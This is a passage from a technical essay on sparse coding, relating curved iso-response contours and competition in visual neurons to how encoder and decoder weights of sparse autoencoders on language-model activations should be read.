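Each of these measurements reduces a unit to one pattern or one curve. Iso-response contours describe more of its behaviour. To draw them, an experimenter chooses two images as axes, forms many mixtures of the two, and connects the mixtures that evoke the same response. Dylan Paiton's essay *Understanding neurons using response geometry* (2021) recommends the most exciting image as one axis, so that the mixtures include stimuli relevant to the unit. The other axis is an image orthogonal to it.

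A linear-nonlinear unit's equal-response contours are straight lines at right angles to its weight vector, because its response depends only on the weighted sum of its inputs. The fixed function applied to that sum can change the spacing of the lines or set some responses to zero, but it cannot bend the lines.

Competition usually bends the contours. In the original two-element dictionary, holding T's response at 0.50 requires a centre pixel brightness of 0.60 when the flanking pixels are grey. When each flank has a brightness of 0.5, it requires 1.06, because L inhibits T. The contour therefore moves away from the origin as the flanks brighten. It consists of straight pieces, with a bend where L switches on. In a large dictionary, many units switch on and off, and the pieces can resemble a smooth curve.

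Golden, Vilankar and colleagues (2016), in *Conjectures regarding the nonlinear geometry of visual neurons*, use this geometry to describe several nonclassical effects together. They associate outward curvature with selectivity and show that overcomplete sparse coding can produce the curvature responsible for end-stopping and gain control. In such a plot, end-stopping appears when the second axis is a pair of bar segments beyond the ends of the preferred bar, and cross-orientation suppression appears when the second axis is the mask grating. In both cases, the added pattern drives the neuron little or not at all but still lowers its response.

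Inward curvature instead describes tolerance. For example, a simplified complex cell has the response √(x² + y²), where x and y are the amounts of two gratings that differ in phase by a quarter cycle. Its contours are circles around the origin, and moving along a circle changes the phase but not the response. Golden and colleagues conclude that standard sparse coding does not produce this tolerance. The excitation between T and the dark copy of L can bend one side of a contour inward, but bright flanks still suppress T, so T is not tolerant in the way the complex cell is.

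The framework describes the effects with a single geometry instead of giving each its own purpose, such as detecting line ends or controlling gain. However, divisive normalisation can also produce contours that bend outward, so this curvature does not identify the mechanism. For example, a normalised unit might respond with x²/(ρ² + x² + y²), where y is the contrast of an orthogonal mask. As y grows, x must also grow to keep the response constant, which bends the contours outward.

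The direction of bending is more informative. With an untuned normalisation pool, masks that drive the pool equally should bend a neuron's contours equally, whatever their orientation. Under sparse coding, the contours should bend most when a mask activates units whose dictionary elements overlap strongly with the neuron's own.

The penalty also affects the shape of the response contours. In *A geometric approach to sparse coding yields insight into nonlinear responses*, Vilankar, Golden and Field (2016) trained a three-element network on two-dimensional data. When λ was 0.001, the contours were nearly straight and all three units responded to almost every input. When λ was 0.25, the contours curved and only two units responded substantially to any given input.

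If inference ran to completion, lowering λ would not make responses nearly linear under an absolute-value penalty. By the scaling rule, lowering λ is equivalent to raising the contrast, so the contours would shrink but keep their bends. However small λ was, only two units would normally respond to any one input. The near-linear result therefore suggests a different penalty or unfinished inference, and Vilankar and colleagues report that curvature depends on the cost function.

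### Hyperselectivity

Two units can prefer the same stimulus but differ in how quickly their responses fall as the stimulus changes. In *Selectivity, hyperselectivity, and the tuning of V1 neurons*, Vilankar and Field (2017) call the preference classic selectivity and the fall-off around it hyperselectivity. In the earlier example with elements spaced around a circle, closer neighbours narrow a unit's tuning without changing its preference.

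A pattern confined to a small region necessarily contains a broad range of spatial frequencies, a trade-off known as the Gabor-Heisenberg limit. A linear neuron's tuning is limited by its dictionary element, so it needs a large receptive field to have very narrow frequency tuning. Competition removes this constraint on the response because neighbouring units can take over when the frequency changes slightly. Vilankar and Field describe a neuron narrowly tuned to a broadband stimulus as only apparently paradoxical. A physiologist who assumed linearity and calculated the size of such a neuron's receptive field from the width of its tuning curve would overestimate it.

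Measurements from macaque V1 support separating the two kinds of selectivity. Goris and colleagues found that neurons differ in how precisely they are tuned to orientation because both their linear receptive fields and the nonlinear sharpening that follows vary. Their model does not include competition between particular features, so the sharpening alone is not evidence for sparse coding.

### Curvature in trained networks

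Paiton and colleagues examined 100 units trained on natural images to find out whether outward curvature is common in a large network. They took 600 cross-sections per unit, each with the unit's element as one axis. For 300 of these, the other axis was another unit's element with the part parallel to the first element removed. For the other 300, it was a random direction orthogonal to the first element. They presented a grid of 900 images in each cross-section, a total of 54 million presentations for each degree of overcompleteness.

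They fitted one quadratic curve to the iso-response contours and another to the fall in response along lines perpendicular to the element. Both fits showed outward curvature in nearly all the cross-sections relevant to the data. Directions based on other elements produced more curvature than random directions. Explaining away predicts this difference, because those elements belong to potential competitors.

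Curvature also increased with overcompleteness. One reason, according to Paiton (2019) in *Analysis and applications of the Locally Competitive Algorithm*, is that the angles between elements shrink as the number of units rises from two to three to four times the number of pixels. The elements then overlap more, so active units inhibit each other more.

Gratings show only part of this selectivity. Paiton and colleagues compared sparse coding with a linear autoencoder and with a sparse autoencoder whose units each applied a fixed S-shaped function. Each network had 768 units and received 256-pixel patches. All three learned oriented elements, but the sparse coding units had the sharpest tuning, as measured by circular variance.

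This comparison mixes two causes, because the networks had learned different weights. A very elongated linear filter can also be narrowly tuned to gratings, even with no curvature in its response. A linear unit that responds to a medium-contrast grating might respond just as strongly to a high-contrast image with no clear orientation. The thesis reports that overcompleteness had a negligible effect on circular variance compared with the choice of nonlinearity, so grating tuning does not always reveal changes in curvature.

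Paiton and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, in which linear units had the same weights as the sparse coding units. For each unit, they selected the patches, out of 100,000 from natural images, that evoked at least half of the unit's maximum response. Fewer patches qualified for the sparse coding units than for the linear units, and those patches were closer in angle to the dictionary elements.

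Some of this difference could come from the threshold rather than competition. With a largest drive of 1 and a threshold of 0.1, a sparse coding unit with no competitors reaches half its maximum response at a drive of 0.55, while a linear unit does so at 0.50. A comparison with thresholded linear units that have the same weights would separate the two effects. Competition probably contributes, though, because the sparse coding units became slightly more selective as overcompleteness increased, while the linear units did not.

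### Curved contours in recordings

Physiologists can find iso-response contours by adjusting each stimulus until the neuron reaches a chosen firing rate. Gollisch and Herz (2012) review this approach in *The iso-response method*. In one of their examples, Horwitz and Hass studied macaque V1 using the activations of the three cone types as the stimulus axes. They wanted to know whether nonlinear integration of the cone signals could explain why colour responses often didn't fit linear models.

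Curvature occurs in the retina too. Paiton and colleagues describe work by Bölinger and Gollisch on salamander ganglion cells, the neurons that send signals out of the retina. Cells selective for uniform contrast across their receptive fields tended to have outward-curving contours, unlike cells without that selectivity. This supports the link between curvature and selectivity but shows that the link is not specific to V1.

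Curvature can arise without recurrent competition. The models that Horwitz and Hass fitted apply a nonlinear function to each input and then add the results. Paiton and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to a two-layer feedforward network, so several linear-nonlinear stages in sequence can produce curved contours. The straight-line prediction applies only to a single linear-nonlinear stage. To attribute curvature in V1 to competition, an experimenter would need to show that the curvature changes when neurons with overlapping receptive fields become more or less active.

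### Robust to some changes, sensitive to others

Outward curvature might make a network more resistant to adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image chosen to cause a large change in the network's output. The most efficient small change follows the gradient, which is at right angles to the iso-response contour. For a linear-nonlinear unit, an attack that raises the response adds the unit's weight pattern to whatever is already in the image. When contours curve outward around a dictionary element, the attack also has to remove patterns that suppress the unit, so the image moves towards the element.

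Paiton and colleagues tested whether this helps in image classification, using handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and small greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10. They compared ordinary feedforward classifiers with classifiers that received input from a sparse coding layer. The networks had the same number of trainable weights and similar accuracy. The attack changed each image until the classifier assigned 90% confidence to a randomly chosen wrong label. In all but one of the two-layer comparisons, the network with sparse coding required a larger change.

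The advantage was smaller for the photographs and for deeper classifiers. The networks also differed in training as well as in competition. The sparse coding layer learned its elements without labels, whereas the ordinary network's first layer learned from the classification task. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the robustness came from curved contours.

Luther and Seung (2022), in *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, found a weakness in the same kind of code. They learned 784 elements from MNIST digits, made small changes to the images, and divided the length of the resulting change in the coefficients by the length of the change in the image. For the pixels themselves this ratio is always 1. The sparse code was least sensitive to random noise, more sensitive to a small step towards another digit, and most sensitive to slight warping that left the digit's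 identity intact. A network trained to classify digits was more sensitive to a step towards another digit than to warping, as a useful classifier should be.

Overlapping elements explain the sensitivity. If two units are active and the image changes by a small amount ε of Φ₁ − Φ₂, one coefficient rises by ε and the other falls by ε. The coefficients change by √2 ε in total length, but the two elements largely cancel in the image, so the image changes much less. The ratio is

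1/√(1 − Φ₁ · Φ₂)

which grows without limit as the overlap approaches 1. For similar elements, the difference Φ₁ − Φ₂ often looks like a slight displacement of one element, which is why warping has such a strong effect.

The elements spaced around a circle show that narrow tuning and high sensitivity have the same source:

| Angle between neighbouring elements | Half-width at contrast 1 | Sensitivity to the difference between two active neighbours |
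|---|---|---|
| 90° | 56.6° | 1.00 |
| 60° | 33.4° | 1.41 |
| 30° | 15.4° | 2.73 |
| 15° | 7.6° | 5.42 |

Combinations of many elements can cancel more completely than any pair. For the first digit in the dataset, 122 units were active. The largest overlap between any two of their elements was about 0.6, and a pair with that overlap gives a sensitivity of only 1.6. But one combination of all the active elements gave a sensitivity of 6.33. Little of the noise lies along such combinations, because on average about 84% of its power is orthogonal to all 122 active elements and does not change the coefficients.

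Luther and Seung also found that sparse codes sometimes made digit classification less accurate. A classifier that gave each digit the label of its nearest training example did worse with sparse codes than with pixels, however many training examples it had. A linear classifier did better with sparse codes than with pixels when it had more than ten labelled examples per digit, but worse when it had fewer. Even with more than ten, features from a random network did at least as well as sparse codes.

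These results are compatible with the robustness that Paiton and colleagues reported. Luther and Seung note that attacks on ordinary feedforward networks often resemble noise, to which sparse codes are relatively insensitive. They also stress that the reported robustness is in the classifier's output, whereas they measured the code itself. If a slight shift of a digit raises one coefficient by ε and lowers a similar unit's coefficient by ε, the changes cancel in the output of a linear classifier that gives both units the same weight. The classifier can learn such weights from many labelled examples, which may be why sparse codes helped only when labels were plentiful. A nearest-neighbour comparison counts every coefficient's change regardless of sign, so the changes can't cancel.

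## What this means for reading encoder and decoder weights in sparse autoencoders

The difference between a unit's dictionary element and its measured response also matters for studying language models. Each layer in these models represents a token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. Models seem to represent more concepts than there are numbers in the list, so the concepts overlap. Sparse autoencoders try to separate them by describing each list as a sparse sum of dictionary elements, as sparse coding does with image patches. Each feature, the counterpart of a unit, has encoder weights for detecting a pattern and decoder weights for adding a pattern to the reconstruction, and the two sets of weights can differ.

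### One pass in place of inference

In the simplest version, feature i has the response aᵢ, and the reconstruction is ŝ:

aᵢ = max(wᵢ · s + βᵢ, 0)

ŝ = Σᵢ aᵢΦᵢ

Here s is the list of activations, wᵢ is the feature's encoder vector, βᵢ is its bias, and the decoder vector Φᵢ is its dictionary element. The function that replaces negative values with zero is called a ReLU. Most sparse autoencoders also use a constant offset, which does not affect the argument. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together so that a few active features reconstruct the activations well.

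The encoder replaces the iterative part of sparse coding. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) explains that sparse coding requires a separate optimisation for every input, whereas a trained encoder needs one forward pass but may return a worse code. This is called amortised inference, because the encoder is optimised once, during training, and then reused for all later inputs.

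A ReLU feature is a linear-nonlinear unit, so its iso-response contours are straight, and all the usual mapping methods would recover its encoder vector. They would recover its decoder vector only if it were parallel to the encoder vector.

If a feature's encoder vector equals its decoder vector and its bias is −λ, the feature responds as a sparse coding unit would without competitors. Any influence from competitors must come from a difference between the two vectors or from a different nonlinearity.

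TopK autoencoders use a different nonlinearity, which keeps the k largest scores for each input and sets the rest to zero. Other features can therefore remove a feature's score but cannot partly reduce it. Consider the three-pixel dictionary, with its short element T = (0, 1, 0) and long element L = (1, 1, 1)/√3, and suppose the decoder vectors also serve as encoder vectors, with no bias. For the images (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), T's responses are 1, 0 and 0 when k is 1, and 1, 1 and 1 when k is 2. Exact inference gives 0.90, 0.44 and 0. TopK cannot produce the intermediate response of 0.44, because that requires graded inhibition.

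### An encoder fitted to three images

A ReLU feature can imitate graded inhibition if its encoder vector differs from its decoder vector. T's decoder vector is still (0, 1, 0), but encoder weights of (−0.46, 0.90, −0.44) with no bias reproduce all three exact responses. The centre weight must be 0.90 to match the response to the single bright pixel. The bright left neighbour must then lower that response by 0.46, and the right neighbour must remove the remaining 0.44.

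The table compares this fitted encoder with exact inference on the two-element dictionary and with an encoder that uses T's decoder vector and a bias of −0.1. The last three images were not used in the fit.

| Image | Exact inference | Decoder vector as encoder | Fitted encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| (0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
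| (0, 0.2, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| (−1, 1, −1) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 |

The negative flanks of the fitted encoder replace the inhibition from L. They work because, in the images used for the fit, bright flanks coincide with an active L. The encoder is also nearly correct for (0.5, 1, 0.5), which resembles those images.

The fitted encoder gives T twice the correct response to (−1, 1, −1), where the flanking pixels are dark. L does not match this image, so it stays inactive and nothing inhibits T. Exact inference therefore gives T the same response as to the single bright pixel. But the fitted encoder's negative flank weights, which reduce the response when the flanks are bright, increase it when they are dark. Using the decoder vector as the encoder gives the correct response here because it leaves out competition. The fitted encoder also makes a smaller error on the faint pixel because,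 without a bias, its output scales with contrast, whereas exact inference subtracts a fixed threshold.

Whether 1.80 is badly wrong depends on the rest of the dictionary. If the dictionary also contained a light-dark copy of L, which excites T, exact inference would give T a response of 1.76, and the same encoder weights would be almost right. So one feature's weights are not enough to judge how well its encoder approximates inference.

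L's encoder can differ from its decoder in the same way. The encoder weights (0.80, 0, 0.83) reproduce L's exact responses to the three original images (0, 0.80 and 1.63). Someone who read only these weights might describe L as a detector of two separate bright pixels, but when L is active, its decoder brightens all three pixels equally.

### How far apart trained encoders and decoders are

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) measured the cosine between each feature's encoder and decoder vectors in two collections of sparse autoencoders. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. In Gemma Scope, trained on the language model Gemma-2-9B, the average cosine was about 0.8 across layers but dropped to about 0.55 in early ones. In Llama Scope, trained on Llama-3.1-8B, the cosines were substantially lower at every depth.

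Two random vectors with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near zero, so a cosine of 0.8 between encoder and decoder vectors is close agreement. The angle between them is still 37°, and 36% of the encoder vector's squared length lies outside the decoder vector's direction. At a cosine of 0.55, the angle is 57° and the share is 70%. The fitted encoders for T and L both have cosines of 0.82 with their decoders. The resemblance to Gemma Scope is a coincidence, but the example shows that a feature's usual competitor can silence it even when its cosine is this high.

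A low cosine does not establish that competition is the cause. An encoder vector may also diverge from its decoder vector so that the feature doesn't respond to a direction in which the activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons. A high cosine can result from a design choice. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) proposes an autoencoder in which each feature's decoder vector is also used to encode the activations, so the two directions always coincide. Such a feature would respond equally to all three images in T's example, whatever its thresholds and gains.

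A more specific test examines how one feature's encoder vector relates to other features' decoder vectors. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, derive an equation for this purpose, which they call the encoder consistency identity. The input s is the reconstruction plus the residual e. Substituting this sum into the encoder's formula gives, for any active feature i,

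0 = (wᵢ · Φᵢ − 1)aᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · Φⱼ)aⱼ + βᵢ + wᵢ · e

where the sum runs over the other features. The first term measures how far the encoder is from returning exactly aᵢ when it reads the feature's own contribution. The sum is cross-talk, the amount that other active features add to this feature's score. The remaining terms are the bias and the encoder's response to whatever the reconstruction leaves out. Since the four terms must cancel, cross-talk that the encoder does not remove has to be offset by another term.

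For T's fitted encoder and the image (1, 1, 0), with the exact responses, the terms are −0.04, 0, 0 and 0.04. The cross-talk is zero because T's encoder vector is orthogonal to L's decoder vector, even though the two decoder vectors overlap by 0.58. If T's decoder vector were also its encoder vector, the cross-talk would be 0.46. Learned competition can therefore appear as a zero inner product between one unit's encoder vector and another's decoder vector when their decoder vectors overlap, and a search for strongly negative inner products would miss it.

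Costa and Tolooshams found the same pattern in trained autoencoders. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from the language model Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features and about 40 active at a time. When the encoder was free to differ from the decoder, features that were often strongly active together tended to have positively overlapping decoder vectors, but the inner product of one feature's encoder vector with another's decoder vector stayed close to zero. This is good evidence that trained encoder weights incorporate the typical competition between features.

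They also explain why one encoder cannot do this perfectly. For a given set of active features, a feature's ideal encoder vector has an inner product of 1 with that feature's decoder vector and 0 with the decoder vectors of the others in the set. A different set requires a different encoder vector. Exact inference therefore changes T's local filter when L becomes active, but a ReLU encoder must use the same vector in both cases.

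Restricting the encoder also changes the dictionary. In one experiment, Costa and Tolooshams forced the encoder and decoder vectors to be equal and have length 1, and used no bias. Features that were often active together became nearly orthogonal, while overlap across the whole dictionary increased. Features that are never active together can overlap without causing cross-talk. The decoder vectors of such an autoencoder thus partly reflect what its encoder could compute.

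A bias removes some of this pressure, but it corrects T's responses only on average. If T's decoder vector served as its encoder, a bias of −0.33 would give a response of 0.67 to all three images. That is the average of the correct responses to the two images that activate T, but it is wrong for each of the three images.

### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is the loss from using a fast encoder instead of solving the sparse inference problem for each input. O'Neill and colleagues formalised it for sparse autoencoders in 2025. The gap depends on the data as well as the encoder, since T's fitted encoder has no error on the three images used to fit it but a large error on the image with dark flanks.

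The gap can be small on familiar data. Costa and Tolooshams measured the correlation between the active features' decoder vectors and the residual, which would be zero if the responses gave the best possible reconstruction from those features. The correlation fell during training in all four kinds of autoencoder but did not reach zero. This test covers only the features the encoder activated, so it can't detect whether the encoder activated the wrong ones.

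In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders and sparse coding could recover combinations of concepts that were absent from the training data. Their smallest example has three concepts, up to two of which can be active at once, and activations with only two dimensions. The training data included concepts 1 and 2 together and concepts 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. A sparse autoencoder failed to recover the missing combination, even when the training supplied the correct concept values. Sparse coding recovered all the combinations, up to a rescaling of each concept.

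This failure has the same cause as T's response to the dark flanks. An encoder trained on typical combinations of concepts can use one concept as a clue to another, and the clue becomes misleading when the combination changes. Iterative inference doesn't rely on such learned clues, because it starts from the dictionary for every input.

In larger simulations, however, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that the main problem was the decoder, whose vectors pointed in substantially wrong directions. They kept a trained autoencoder's decoder and replaced its encoder with FISTA, an iterative method that alternates between taking a small step to reduce the reconstruction error and applying a threshold. This barely improved recovery of the true concepts, whether FISTA started from zero or from the encoder's output. When FISTA used the true dictionary in place of the learned decoder, a simple classifier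 could identify from its responses whether a concept was present in unfamiliar combinations, with about 97% accuracy.

The three-pixel example assumes that the dictionary is correct. If the dictionary is wrong, exact inference still finds the best sparse description, but in terms of the wrong elements. Comparing an encoder with iterative inference can therefore reveal errors in the encoder, but it cannot confirm that a feature represents a real concept.

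More training data did not help the autoencoders in these simulations. With 100 concepts, 10 active at a time and 47-dimensional activations, FISTA paired with a conventional dictionary-learning method recovered the concepts almost perfectly after about 1,000 training examples. The autoencoders did not match its performance at any sample size. But the conventional method also failed with thousands of concepts, so it is not a ready solution for large models.

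Other comparisons are more favourable to iterative inference. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, cites earlier work in which iterative methods reduced the amortisation gap and improved reconstruction. His TopK autoencoders use the decoder vectors as encoder vectors and restrict each vector to a few randomly chosen dimensions of the activations. He compared them with unrestricted autoencoders of the same parameter count and attributed part of the remaining difference in performance to the encoder.

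For this kind of comparison, Mendoza-Smith replaces the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit. The algorithm picks the feature whose decoder vector best matches the residual and adds it to the active set. It then recalculates all the active features' responses to minimise the squared error and updates the residual. It repeats these steps until k features are active. With k = 2, T's responses to the three images are 1, 0.5 and 0. Recalculating the responses produces the graded inhibition that a single TopK step lacks.

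These results are compatible with those of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, because reconstruction and concept recovery are different goals. With a fixed decoder, better inference can reduce reconstruction error even if none of the decoder vectors corresponds to a real concept.

On real language models, the advantage of sparse coding has so far been small. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on eight text datasets, using activations from Gemma-2-2B. Mean accuracy was 95.8% with sparse coding, 94.6% with a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% with the raw activations. The sparse coding method learned its own dictionary, so its lead over the autoencoder cannot be attributed to inference alone. The comparison also did not deliberately test unfamiliar combinations, where an amortised encoder should do worst.

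### Feature absorption

A feature can also fail to activate when the concept it seems to represent is present. In 2024, Chanin and colleagues described a form of this problem called feature absorption. For example, one feature might activate on most words that begin with S but not on "short", because a more specific feature for that word already includes the information about its first letter.

Absorption is a case of explaining away. Suppose an activation has two numbers and is (1, 0) for an ordinary word that begins with S and (1, 1) for "short", where the second number represents the rest of the word's meaning. A combined element, (1, 1)/√2, describes "short" with less total activity than the separate elements (1, 0) and (0, 1). The combined element already accounts for the initial S, so the general feature for S stays inactive on "short".

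The general feature has the encoder vector (1, −1), so its response is 1 to the ordinary word and 0 to "short". Its decoder vector is (1, 0), and the cosine between the two vectors is 0.71. From the decoder vector alone, the feature looks like a simple representation of the letter, because the exception for "short" appears only in the negative encoder weight.

Better inference would not remove this exception, because with λ = 0.1, exact inference also silences the general feature for "short", just as the combined element P silenced V in the plaid example. Absorption is therefore not an amortisation error. Costa and Tolooshams cite a 2026 theory by William Dorrell that supports this view by explaining absorption through the conditions that an optimal sparse dictionary must meet.

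If a feature for words that begin with S stays silent on some of those words, that is a serious fault for a researcher using it to find every such word, but not for one who wants the sparsest description of the activations. Whether an end-stopped unit's silence is a fault also depends on the aim, because the short segment it represents is still in the image when an element representing a longer segment takes over.

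To look for absorption, a researcher can collect inputs that contain the concept but do not activate its feature, and compare that feature's decoder vector with those of the active features. A large overlap with one of them would suggest that it represents the concept instead. Switching off the inactive feature would reveal nothing, because its contribution is already zero.

### What each set of weights can show

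Decoder weights show what a feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active, so they are the right weights to examine for questions about a feature's effects. Liu and Deng multiplied decoder vectors by the matrix that converts a model's final activations into scores for the next token, to list the tokens each feature should promote. They then selected features whose lists had a coherent meaning and switched them off one at a time by subtracting each feature's response times its decoder vector from the activations.

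Removing a selected feature changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. Removing a comparison feature, with a decoder vector of similar length but no coherent token list, changed the score by about 0.1 at most. This is strong evidence that decoder weights can predict a feature's effect on the output. As Liu and Deng acknowledge, it provides no evidence about what activates the feature, because the intervention removes only what the feature adds through its decoder vector.

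A ReLU feature's encoder vector and bias determine its response to every possible input, including inputs unlike any in the training data. Encoder weights are harder to interpret than decoder weights because a negative weight may mean either that a pattern is evidence against the feature's concept or that another feature usually represents that pattern. Comparing the encoder vector with other features' decoder vectors can help distinguish these cases.

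Reading only a feature's encoder weights or only its decoder weights can miss its role entirely. In Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and Deng found that almost no early-layer decoder vectors promoted a coherent set of output tokens, but many encoder vectors in those layers matched a coherent set of input tokens. The pattern reversed in late layers, and over half of the final layer's decoder vectors promoted a coherent set of output tokens. In Gemma-2 models, which use the same matrix for input and output tokens, the encoder and decoder tests gave similar results.

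Activations on varied inputs show how a feature behaves on the data the model encounters. Researchers usually collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and summarise what they share. This is like testing a visual neuron with only the bar that excites it most, because the strongest activations may all come from inputs that lack the feature's usual competitors. Researchers could instead vary the context, as physiologists do when they lengthen a bar or add a mask, by testing the same concept alone, with concepts that often accompany it, and in rare combinations.

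Running iterative inference on the same inputs with the same decoder would be a useful check on the encoder. If the two methods give similar responses for a feature, its encoder vector is a good summary of how the feature competes with others. Otherwise, the feature's response depends on a pattern the encoder learned from its training data. A small disagreement may reflect only a different level of sparsity, because the comparison requires choosing λ or k.

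### Where the analogy with cortex stops

In the sparse coding account of V1, the neurons themselves compete. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train on a language model's activations. Competition among its features reflects how the autoencoder divides up those activations and is not evidence that the language model performs sparse inference.

A ReLU feature is a linear-nonlinear unit, so it also has no nonclassical effects in the sense that applies to V1. Its behaviour looks surprising only if you expect the decoder vector to be its filter.

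Removing a competing feature also has different effects in sparse coding and in autoencoders. In the sparse coding model, removing L from the dictionary would raise T's response to (1, 1, 1) from 0 to 0.90, much as silencing layer 6 restored an end-stopped cell's response to long bars. If L were deleted from a trained ReLU autoencoder, T would stay at 0, because T's own encoder weights produce the suppression. In a TopK autoencoder, deleting an active feature can let another take its place, but the scores of the other active features do not change.

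Surround effects have no direct counterpart in a standard sparse autoencoder either, because it encodes each token or image patch separately. Mencattini and colleagues point out that shuffling the vision model's patch activations before encoding them only shuffles the resulting codes. Each activation may already carry information from other patches, but the autoencoder's features do not interact across neighbouring patches. As a result, a feature for grass may fail to activate on some patches in the middle of a lawn.

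Their remedy resembles the long-range links that Capparelli and colleagues added to sparse coding. It estimates part of each patch's code from neighbouring patches and penalises differences between neighbours in that part. In simulations with known concepts, this method recovered the concepts better in 288 of 300 settings. The link to V1 is only partial, because the method mainly encourages neighbouring patches to share features, whereas the surround in V1 most often suppresses responses.
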